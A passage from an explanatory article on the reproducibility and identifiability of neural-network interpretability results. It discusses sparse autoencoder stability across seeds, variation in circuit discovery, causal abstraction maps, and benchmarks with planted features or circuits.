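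It is also unclear how far the experiment separates the effect of more data from that of longer training. The paper says that the number of training steps was the same for every amount of data, but also that each activation was used only once, in batches of 2,048. These statements are hard to reconcile, because five million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training alone increases overlap.

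Results depend on which texts the researcher chooses, as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues also selected activations that were as different from one another as possible, instead of sampling at random. This improved auto-interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but worsened reconstruction.

### Whether the label and the effect recur too

Two matched directions may still differ in what activates them or in how they affect the model's output. In the example of latent 1507, both dictionaries have a latent for comparative adjectives and adverbs, and the two directions are very similar. Both matchings paired another two latents with a similarity of about 0.5, although the description from the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens mentions medical topics and the one from the reference mentions mathematical expressions and code.

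Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether the effect recurs. The study used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into lists of numbers. Li trained five dictionaries from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each dictionary, and matched every one to a latent in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution and recorded the change in the model's output, δ₁, then separately removed its partner's contribution and recorded δ₂. The error is

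ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

where the sums run over 500 images that Li had not used for training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two effects is no more than half the size of the original effect.

The share that passed was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second dictionary had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the partners. The effects of many latents therefore recur, but the number depends heavily on the layer and the dictionary. The dictionaries in the setting with the lowest share were barely sparse, with 552 latents active at a typical position.

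A similarity of 0.7 was not enough to predict a pass. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs exceeded that threshold for both encoder and decoder, and 208 of them failed. Some algebra shows why the threshold is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where the edit takes place, before the rest of the network responds, the error for a pair is

1 + r² − 2·r·c·ρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the latents' values across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is smallest when r equals c·ρ, and it is then 1 − (c·ρ)². With c = 0.7, it can't be lower than 0.51, even if both latents are active in exactly the same places. Getting it down to 0.25 requires c·ρ to be at least 0.87.

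When Li fitted a rule for predicting passes from the directions alone, the best threshold for decoder similarity was 0.96. If language models behave similarly, the shared fractions of 30% to 42% overstate how many latents one could swap between dictionaries without changing the result of an ablation. The error at the edited layer predicted passes better, with 23 to 34 mistakes among the 2,560 pairs compared with 57 to 86 for the directions. Measuring this error also takes much less computation than running the rest of the network, though it missed at least one pair whose effects consistently differed at the output.

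Li also planned to test whether matched latents keep the same names, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. But depending on the setting, only 3 to 65 of the 640 sampled latents responded mainly to one type of object, too few for a comparison.

### Circuits on resampled prompts

A circuit is supposed to explain a model's behavior on many prompts. Méloux and colleagues patched individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. A connection with an average effect of 1 logit would thus often have an effect of around 0.5 or 1.5 logits on a given prompt. Most automated searches estimate these effects from gradients instead of patching every connection. With the simplest gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

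A search that averages these effects and keeps the largest will make different choices on different samples. Méloux and colleagues measured this with a bootstrap, which draws a new data set of the same size at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats. They ran the whole search on 100 such data sets for each of three tasks and three models. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated data sets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

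They suggest that the mechanism may be more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. This explanation is puzzling because a newly generated data set also has sampling noise, which a bootstrap is meant to imitate. The averages may not be comparable. For instance, the subject-verb agreement task has no paraphrased version, so the average for paraphrases covers fewer tasks.

Changing the settings had larger effects. The circuits with an index of 0.086 came from the same model and prompts, but used different ways of averaging the scores and different replacements for the ablated activations. In the task with two names, like the sentence about Mary and John, two methods for estimating effects produced circuits of nine and six connections with one in common, an index of 0.071.

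The circuits for the two-name task were poor explanations of the model. They gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so we can't infer much from the differences between them about whether an adequate circuit would be stable. The greater-than result is more worrying because both circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts, yet they shared only three connections.

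Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average index over at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also note that the index counts every connection equally, so changes in less important connections might lower it even when the core of the circuit is stable.

### Different circuits with similar performance

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, which was copying, the model receives five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurs in the training text, and added a mixed condition. For each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per condition, 75 in total, using a new set of sequences for each circuit.

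Circuits from the same band had an average overlap index of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The index was 0.01 to 0.03 lower for circuits from different bands. That gap is small but statistically reliable, and a researcher could easily take it as evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To check, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band where the search had found the extra connections, and by 73.3 points on the other bands. The gain on the other bands was thus 97% as large, and in the smaller models it was between 81% and 96% as large. So the extra connections help the model copy every kind of word.

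Whole circuits were less interchangeable than that ratio suggests. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two higher-frequency bands were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words contain more connections. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, the size difference was absent and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

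A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The opening token determines whether the model must copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, ablations confirmed that copying relied on the attention heads and the table on the MLP layers. In these six, circuits for the same rule had an average index of 0.79 and worked equally well on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can detect two mechanisms this distinct, but it might miss less distinct ones in a model trained on ordinary text.

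### One task analyzed in 15,840 ways

*Explanation Multiplicity*, by Ajay Mahale, reaches a less reassuring conclusion about whether two competent analysts would write the same statement about the same model. The study concerns the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the two-name task, and varied the search objective, the replacement for ablated activations, the source of altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt template and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

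Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how spread out it was. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers (41.1% of the combinations), and the next most common placed it in late layers (28.5%).

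Much of this disagreement is about circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the figure fell to 27.1%. Differences in size also lower the Jaccard index, whose median was 0.04. About 18% of pairs compare a circuit of 10 connections with one of 10,000, and these pairs can't score above 0.001.

The following table shows how often two circuits of the same size led to different statements, for some of the sizes in the study. (These statements still describe how spread out the circuit is, which makes the overall figure 27.5% instead of 27.1%.)

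| Connections | Circuits | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, which disagreed 42.3% of the time, so the search does detect something about the model. But they were more stable only at sizes up to 200 connections. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections include every component of the network, so they always produce the same statement.

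The overall average mostly reflects the smallest circuits. Pairs of ten-connection circuits make up 53% of same-size pairs and about 87% of the disagreements. Dropping these pairs wouldn't remove the problem, because circuits with 20 to 2,000 connections disagreed 34% to 58% of the time. At 5,000 and 10,000 connections the disagreement disappears, but any random circuit of that size would produce the same statement.

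Mahale proposes that analysts list every setting they consider defensible, run all the combinations, and file the most common statement only if it accounts for at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the results, depending on the tolerance. They would also report how many combinations produced no circuit. The most common statement in this study, at 41.1%, falls far short. Under this criterion, a regulator needn't decide which setting is correct. However, an analyst could pass by listing only settings that agree, so someone else would have to check the list.

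### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale's study and Makou and colleagues' study partly answer different questions. Two circuits can perform equally well on each other's data and still lie mostly in different layers, so a claim about layers can change when performance does not. The studies also differ in what they varied. Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts but mostly kept one search method, with one threshold per model, whereas Mahale changed nearly everything. In Mahale's study, the sample of prompts mattered least. Holding it constant lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while holding the evaluation metric constant lowered it by 13.8.

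But they also disagree about function. Mahale argues that the circuits in the study are not interchangeable, because they succeed and fail on different prompts. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right in 60.3% of cases, but this is almost exactly what one would expect from their accuracy alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

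It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The value was 0.015.

This argument is weaker against Makou and colleagues than it seems. Their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, where average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts. The same calculation with the four models' accuracies gives 79% to 92%, so kappa would probably be close to zero there too. At accuracies this high, a kappa near zero only means that the circuits' occasional mistakes fall on different prompts, and the circuits could still be using the same mechanism.

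A simpler explanation for the low agreement among Mahale's smallest circuits is that they apparently can't do the task on their own. These circuits have only ten connections each and make up a third of the circuits in the study. Their accuracy was 51%, about what guessing would achieve if a correct answer means preferring the right one of two names, while the largest circuits reached 95%. By contrast, every circuit that Makou and colleagues extracted from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

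Such weak circuits probably survived because of the evaluation metrics. Of Mahale's four metrics, comprehensiveness normally measures how much damage removing a circuit does, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit performs alone. Removing ten connections may be enough to break a behavior that those connections can't produce alone. Comprehensiveness rejected 13 of 3,960 combinations and sufficiency rejected 3,083, so more than half of the surviving circuits came from comprehensiveness.

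The results also depend on the search method. Mahale used methods that score connections with gradients. Makou and colleagues tried one of these on their copying task. In the four larger models, circuits of the same sizes as before were only 2% to 15% accurate, and they had to be two to five times as large to reach half of the models' accuracy.

The most useful next step would be to repeat Mahale's analysis with only the circuits that reproduce most of the model's performance. If the statements about them still conflicted, the problem would lie in the explanations and not in a loose standard for accepting circuits. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it. For now, the study is good evidence that published settings, taken together, don't determine a single account of this task, but weaker evidence that good circuits for the task work in different ways.

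### What voting over repeated runs can repair

Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping only the connections that appear in most of the runs. This works well against random noise. Suppose a useless connection has a 10% chance of entering the circuit in each run. If the runs are independent, it has a 2.8% chance of appearing in at least two of three runs (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). A useful connection with a 90% chance per run has a 97.2% chance of being kept.

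Their data roughly fit this pattern. About 90% of the connections found in only one condition appeared in just one of the three runs, while between 57% and 82% of those found in all five conditions appeared in every run. The main text reports that majority voting raised accuracy by about five percentage points, but a summary table attributes the same gain to the union of the circuits, which would be larger and might do better for that reason alone.

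Requiring a connection to appear every time would be too strict. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, and adding those found in three or four conditions restored nearly all of it. The strict rule probably fails because the model has several routes for the same information and the search keeps a different one each time. Voting can't resolve this variation. If the search picks one of two equally good routes at random, a vote across three runs will keep one of them, but a vote across three new runs could easily keep the other. With three such routes, there is a 22% chance that each run picks a different one and the vote keeps none.

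For dictionaries, the equivalent of voting is to pool latents from several seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicates from independently trained dictionaries, kept the 16,384 latents that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. Pooling makes the list of latents more reproducible but drops rare ones, like the latent for Supreme Court citations. In their tests, further training moved some of the stable latents toward less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

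Voting and pooling don't correct an error that every run repeats. A latent that tracks the word "papers" may recur under every seed because the word is always in the input, and latents of that kind also appear in untrained networks. The result of a vote across settings also depends on which settings the researcher includes. In Mahale's study, the metric that rejected almost nothing supplied 52% of the votes, although it accounted for only a quarter of the combinations.

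## When several explanations pass the same tests

Repeating a search can't show which of two equally good routes a model relies on. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations are compatible with only one value of it. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests, apart from differences researchers agreed to ignore.

### Two routes to one output

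*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of the problem the two teams with rival sentiment circuits faced, and it is small enough to check by hand. If we apply the example to film reviews, the input is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the model outputs 1 ("positive") if at least one of them is 1. To run a circuit alone, the researcher sets everything outside it to 0.

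| Test | Model | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative review, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative review, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary reviews, all three circuits match the model and so have perfect faithfulness, although the two smaller ones are incompatible. Testing more ordinary reviews would only repeat the top two rows of the table.

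Interventions on single components do distinguish these circuits. If we set A to 1 while the model processes a negative review, the model outputs "positive", but the circuit containing only B still predicts "negative", so we can rule it out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. These are interchange interventions because they give A or B the value it would have on a positive review.

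Adding tests can only shorten the list of explanations that pass them all. But a large network may use a second route only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), some of whom later ran the bootstrap experiments on circuits, tried to count how many explanations a network can have. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

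They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret its neurons, in this case as logic gates such as AND and OR. An interpretation gives each neuron a gate and a threshold that converts its activation to 0 or 1. The interpretation is consistent if applying each neuron's gate to the binary values of its input neurons always gives that neuron's own binary value. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables under interchange interventions.

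| What can vary | Test | Passed in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Same answers as the full network | 85 circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Consistent gates | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Interchange accuracy of 100% | Both algorithms tried |
| The neurons that carry the algorithm's variables | Interchange accuracy of 100% | 159 placements |

The circuits and their interpretations give 45,543 explanations, and the placements give another 159. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations cannot be unique across levels of abstraction, because researchers can describe one circuit in more or less detail. Differences in level don't explain these counts, because Méloux and colleagues kept the level of abstraction fixed within each strategy.

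The total still overstates how much the interpretations differ. For one circuit in another XOR network, they list all 24 interpretations. In the first, the output neuron computes "not p", where p is a neuron in the layer below. In the second, it computes "q and not p", where q is another neuron in that layer. These gates give different outputs only when p and q are both 0, which none of the four inputs produces. Grouping the interpretations that give every neuron the same value on every input reduces the 24 to six.

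The remaining six differ in how they convert activations to binary values. One neuron's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. With a low threshold the neuron computes "not both", and with a high threshold it computes "neither". An explanation that allowed three values could describe the neuron without choosing between these, so there are several explanations partly because only binary variables are allowed.

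In the same network, four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR also passed. Two of them, "either and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent, and the other two add a redundant step. But the location of "either" is ambiguous, because two different neurons pass the test for it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

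Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is a reason to hope that language models, which perform many tasks, have fewer explanations per task. But they also have far more components, and in these experiments the number of explanations rose steeply with network size. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

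### How much freedom the translation may have

The strategy that starts with an algorithm relies on causal abstraction, a theory under which a network implements an algorithm if the two respond alike to matching interventions. Researchers match the interventions using an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's values into the same number of new values, some of which represent a variable of the algorithm. They replace those values with the ones from another input, as in any interchange intervention, then reverse the map, let the network finish and compare its answer with the algorithm's.

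Researchers usually train the map to make the answers match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can take any form, the test can't show which algorithm a network uses, because every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. It also assumes that every layer gives each input its own activation and can lead to every output.

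If each input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable and put it among the numbers to be swapped. The inverse map can then produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer. In that case the map computes the algorithm, and the network only supplies a distinct activation for each input.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the two-name task, with one inner variable that records the order of the names. With a flexible map, itself a neural network, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. In a trained model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step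 3,000. A linear map came close to 100% only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it. For an algorithm that merely copies its first input before computing the answer, accuracy stayed near 50%, about chance, even with a flexible map. Maps trained on one set of names also did badly on sentences with new names. Testing on new names is therefore an easy precaution, though it can't prove that a map is right.

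Restricting the map makes the test informative again because an algorithm can now fail it, but it requires an assumption about how the network stores information. If a linear map fails, the network may not implement the algorithm, or it may store the variable in a form that no linear map can isolate. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map with a lower score and a complicated one with a higher score. They suggest using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage.

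In a similar dispute about computers and brains, the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. It describes a network in which researchers found no match between groups of neurons and an algorithm's variables until they rotated the activations. The claim that this network implements the algorithm is true if rotations are allowed, but unsupported otherwise.

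Even a linear map can be too permissive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe maps that connect two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose a layer stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and its grammatical number as n (−1 for singular), and later layers choose a plural verb if n is above zero. Consider the map

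u = g and w = n − g

For "man", u is −1 and w is 0. Replacing u with its value for "woman" and reversing the map gives n = w + u = 1, so the model now writes "are" instead of "is". The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which it doesn't.

Sutter and colleagues trained linear maps that produced this absurd effect in a real language model. They also looked for the "carry" of schoolbook addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier researchers had failed to find it with rotations, but with a slightly more flexible linear map, Sutter and colleagues found two dimensions that controlled the tens digit. Deleting those dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which gives little support to the claim that the model's addition depends on this carry. The model may still make some use of them, since the drop is a little larger than for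 random pairs of dimensions and other components may have compensated for the loss. Such a map could be misleading even if it were the only one to pass the test, so this problem is separate from identifiability.

### Queries, explanations and errors

To compare such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts the three choices that it leaves to researchers into mathematical form. What to explain becomes a set of queries about the network, with a weight for each, and D measures the error of an answer. The risk of an allowed explanation e is its average error:

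L(e) = weighted average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Residual risk is the lowest value of L that any allowed explanation achieves. If it is high, every allowed explanation fits badly. The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation achieves the lowest value.

Suppose half the reviews given to the network with two routes are positive. The researcher weights ordinary runs at ½, runs with A set to 1 at ¼, and runs with B set to 1 at ¼, and counts each wrong answer as an error of 1. The circuit containing only A is wrong when B is set to 1 on a negative review, so its risk is ¼ × ½ = 0.125. The circuit containing only B has the same risk, and the circuit containing both has a risk of 0.

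A researcher who considered only one-component circuits would therefore have a residual risk of 0.125 and two explanations tied for best. Allowing both components removes the error and the tie. If the only queries were ordinary runs, the residual risk would be zero for either class, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the scores.

The same scheme covers familiar measures. Interchange accuracy, for example, is 1 − L if the queries are equally weighted interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as 1. This form shows that the score depends on which interventions the researcher included.

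Several explanations can pass the same tests for two reasons, which call for different remedies. In underspecification, the data do not rule out enough explanations. For instance, a flexible probe could separate positive from negative reviews in a training set by many different rules, most of which would fail on other texts. The remedy is to restrict the rules the probe can learn by limiting or penalizing its complexity. In overdetermination, the network itself has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behavior. The researcher then needs richer interventions, such as manipulating each mechanism separately.

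The position paper associates underspecification mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders, and overdetermination mainly with causal methods. The division isn't clean, because unrestricted alignment maps cause problems in a causal method, and fixing them requires a narrower class of maps. Applying the wrong remedy can also exclude the only correct answer, as happens in the example with two routes if we allow only the smallest circuits that work on ordinary reviews.

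Any task becomes identifiable if the researcher allows only one explanation. The framework permits this if the researcher discloses the restriction, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. A high residual risk may then show that the restriction was a bad choice. Dropping queries, by contrast, can never single out one explanation when several are perfect.

### Realists, pragmatists and simplicity

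A realist holds that a network implements a particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can currently prove which one. On this view, if several explanations pass the same tests, the tests are inadequate, and better ones will distinguish between the explanations. The network with two routes supports the realist, because it uses both components and two extra interventions establish this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject realism, but points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters even more to realists than to others.

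Realism is harder to defend where the rival explanations differ only in wording, as the two equivalent formulas for XOR do, or where the answer depends on which translations count. A realist can reply that once the class of translations is fixed, there is a fact about whether the network implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also list conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part must carry the information, the system must use it for the task, and the part must be capable of getting it wrong. The second condition would exclude the map from gender to verbs, even though that map passes the intervention test.

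Pragmatists accept any explanation that predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues also think the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' "illusions" is easier to settle once each side says whether it wants to control the model or describe its normal mechanism.

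The pragmatic view works only if the explanations are interchangeable for the intended purpose. Either small circuit is good enough for predicting the verdict on ordinary reviews. But someone who wants to stop the model from answering "positive", and who disables A because the first circuit contains nothing else, will see no change. Claims of usefulness also need a comparison with random networks.

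Others would choose the simplest explanation, perhaps considering the other explanatory virtues too. This can shorten the list, but the circuits A alone and B alone are equally simple. Swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats them alike must give both circuits the same score. Sparsity didn't single out one explanation in the enumeration study either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an explanation that differs in other ways.

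### What to report when a tie remains

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation the evidence allows. If ordinary reviews were the only evidence on the two-route network, researchers should report that either component is sufficient and that the data don't show which one the model uses.

The report should also state the residual risk, the restrictions on the class of explanations and the interventions that the researcher tried. Stating what all the remaining explanations have in common also helps, since that conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between them. For example, a claim that a layer contains the information needed for the verdict may hold even if the claim about a particular component doesn't. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't by itself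 establish where the network represents each variable, so a claim about location needs separate evidence.

Small differences in score are a poor basis for choosing between explanations that pass the same tests. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that, of two circuits of equal size, the one with the higher faithfulness score can be worse at reproducing the intact model's behavior. This happens because the test replaces the activations around a circuit, and the replacement disrupts some circuits more than others.

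Researchers cannot list every explanation of a large language model, but they can search for alternatives to the first circuit they find, for instance by rerunning the search with that circuit's components excluded. They can then look for an intervention for which the circuits predict different results. If they find an alternative but no such intervention, they should report both circuits. If they find no alternative, they should report how extensively they searched, because a search that stopped at the first good circuit could not have found another.

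## Tests against known answers and practical use

A search for rival circuits can't show whether the true explanation was among the candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained language model. Researchers can instead test their method on a system whose mechanism they know. They train a working network to contain a particular circuit or behavior, then check whether their usual tools find it. Analysts with a business database rarely have this option. A bank can invent records of customers who default for reasons the analysts chose, but it can't create real customers who do so.

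### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues, who also compared dictionaries with frozen random versions, tried this on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each activation was a sum

x = b₁·c₁·t₁ + b₂·c₂·t₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀·c₃₂₀₀·t₃₂₀₀

where the t's are the true directions, b is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if not, and c is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at once. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, so both settings matched the truth, and then found the latent closest to each true feature.

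When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK design, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of activations, explained about 67% of the variance. But only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries also recovered almost nothing. (A Matryoshka dictionary is trained so that its first latents can reconstruct the activation without the rest.)

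Korznikov and colleagues credit TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. If they are right, TopK benefited from the false assumption that every activation contains the same number of features. Most activations contained between about 11 and 29, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, allows for that variation.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

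This is partly because rare features hardly affect the average error. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. Using a latent to represent a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations would barely reduce the average error during training.

This can't explain the failures that occurred when all features were equally common. Those probably occurred because a large dictionary can reconstruct activations from directions that aren't true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length (0.35²). If each of 20 such steps removed 12% of what was left, about 8% of the original squared length would remain (0.88²⁰), even if none of the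 directions were a true feature. An autoencoder that chooses all its latents at once will reconstruct less accurately than this stepwise method would with the same directions, but it has also fitted its directions to the data.

The experiment's main limitation is that its features occur independently, whereas concepts in real text often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. That is plausible, but their 100-dimensional space is also unusually crowded. Two random directions in it have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 features together produce interference of about 0.45 (√20 × 0.1) when reading a feature of strength 1.

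The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at once, which reduces the interference to about 0.21. The data also include some of the missing structure. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, like "golden retriever", can occur only when a more general one, like "dog", is present.

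They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents and scored each latent by how well its activity matched that of the closest true feature. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. This can't be compared directly with the 7% to 9% above, because it ignores features that no latent matches. A dictionary of this size could have a perfect F1 and still miss three quarters of the features.

The best design was Matryoshka, which failed in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, so the ranking depends on how researchers build the data and measure success. In both studies, reconstruction was a poor guide to how well a dictionary recovered the true features. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed the data poorly. Matching Pursuit dictionaries, which choose latents one at a time as in the calculation above, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number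 of dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, apparently because the crowding gave it more ways to fit the data with wrong directions.

Planted features can also test the scores that researchers use to compare dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether common scores rise with the true quality of dictionaries trained on data with planted features. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, correlated negatively with true quality when many latents were deleted. On dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, this score and a related one fell during training when 500 latents were deleted, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Chanin advises against using either score. Probing over 113 data sets was the most reliable score.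 Auto-interpretability and fact editing can't be tested this way, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and there is no language model to edit.

The same failures might not occur in language models, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. They placed no other restriction on what the model could learn. The output of each MLP layer is exactly a sum of eight known directions, which is the form a sparse autoencoder assumes.

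An autoencoder with the right number of latents and the right sparsity reconstructed one layer's output with a normalized error of only 0.038. But the latent closest to each neuron's direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with it, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. It therefore recovered the neurons' directions more accurately than the autoencoder did, although 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45°.

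### Networks with built-in circuits

Testing a circuit search requires a network with a known circuit. The compiled Tracr networks that Shi and colleagues tested have one. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, they are unlike trained networks, since most of their weights and activations are zero. A search method could do well on them and badly elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more ordinary networks to contain the same circuits:

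1. Assign each working part of a Tracr network to a component of a new transformer that also has spare components.
2. Run both networks on one input, but give a part of the Tracr network, and the matching component of the new one, the values they would have on another input. Penalize the new network if its output differs from Tracr's.
3. Swap the value of a spare component in the same way, and penalize the new network if its output changes.

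Without the last step, the spare components still affected the output, so the intended circuit was only part of the mechanism. The collection has 86 small networks, including one that performs a simplified version of the two-name task.

On 16 of these networks, a search that patches connections one after another clearly outperformed one that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, which used circuits people had found by hand as the right answers, had not shown which method was better. A simple gradient method did poorly, perhaps partly because training had left these networks with very small gradients, which puts such methods at a disadvantage.

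The known answers may also be imperfect. When Gupta and colleagues set components' values to zero instead of swapping or averaging them, some components outside the built-in circuits affected the output. They note that this may be because zero ablation is unreliable or because the circuits are not entirely correct.

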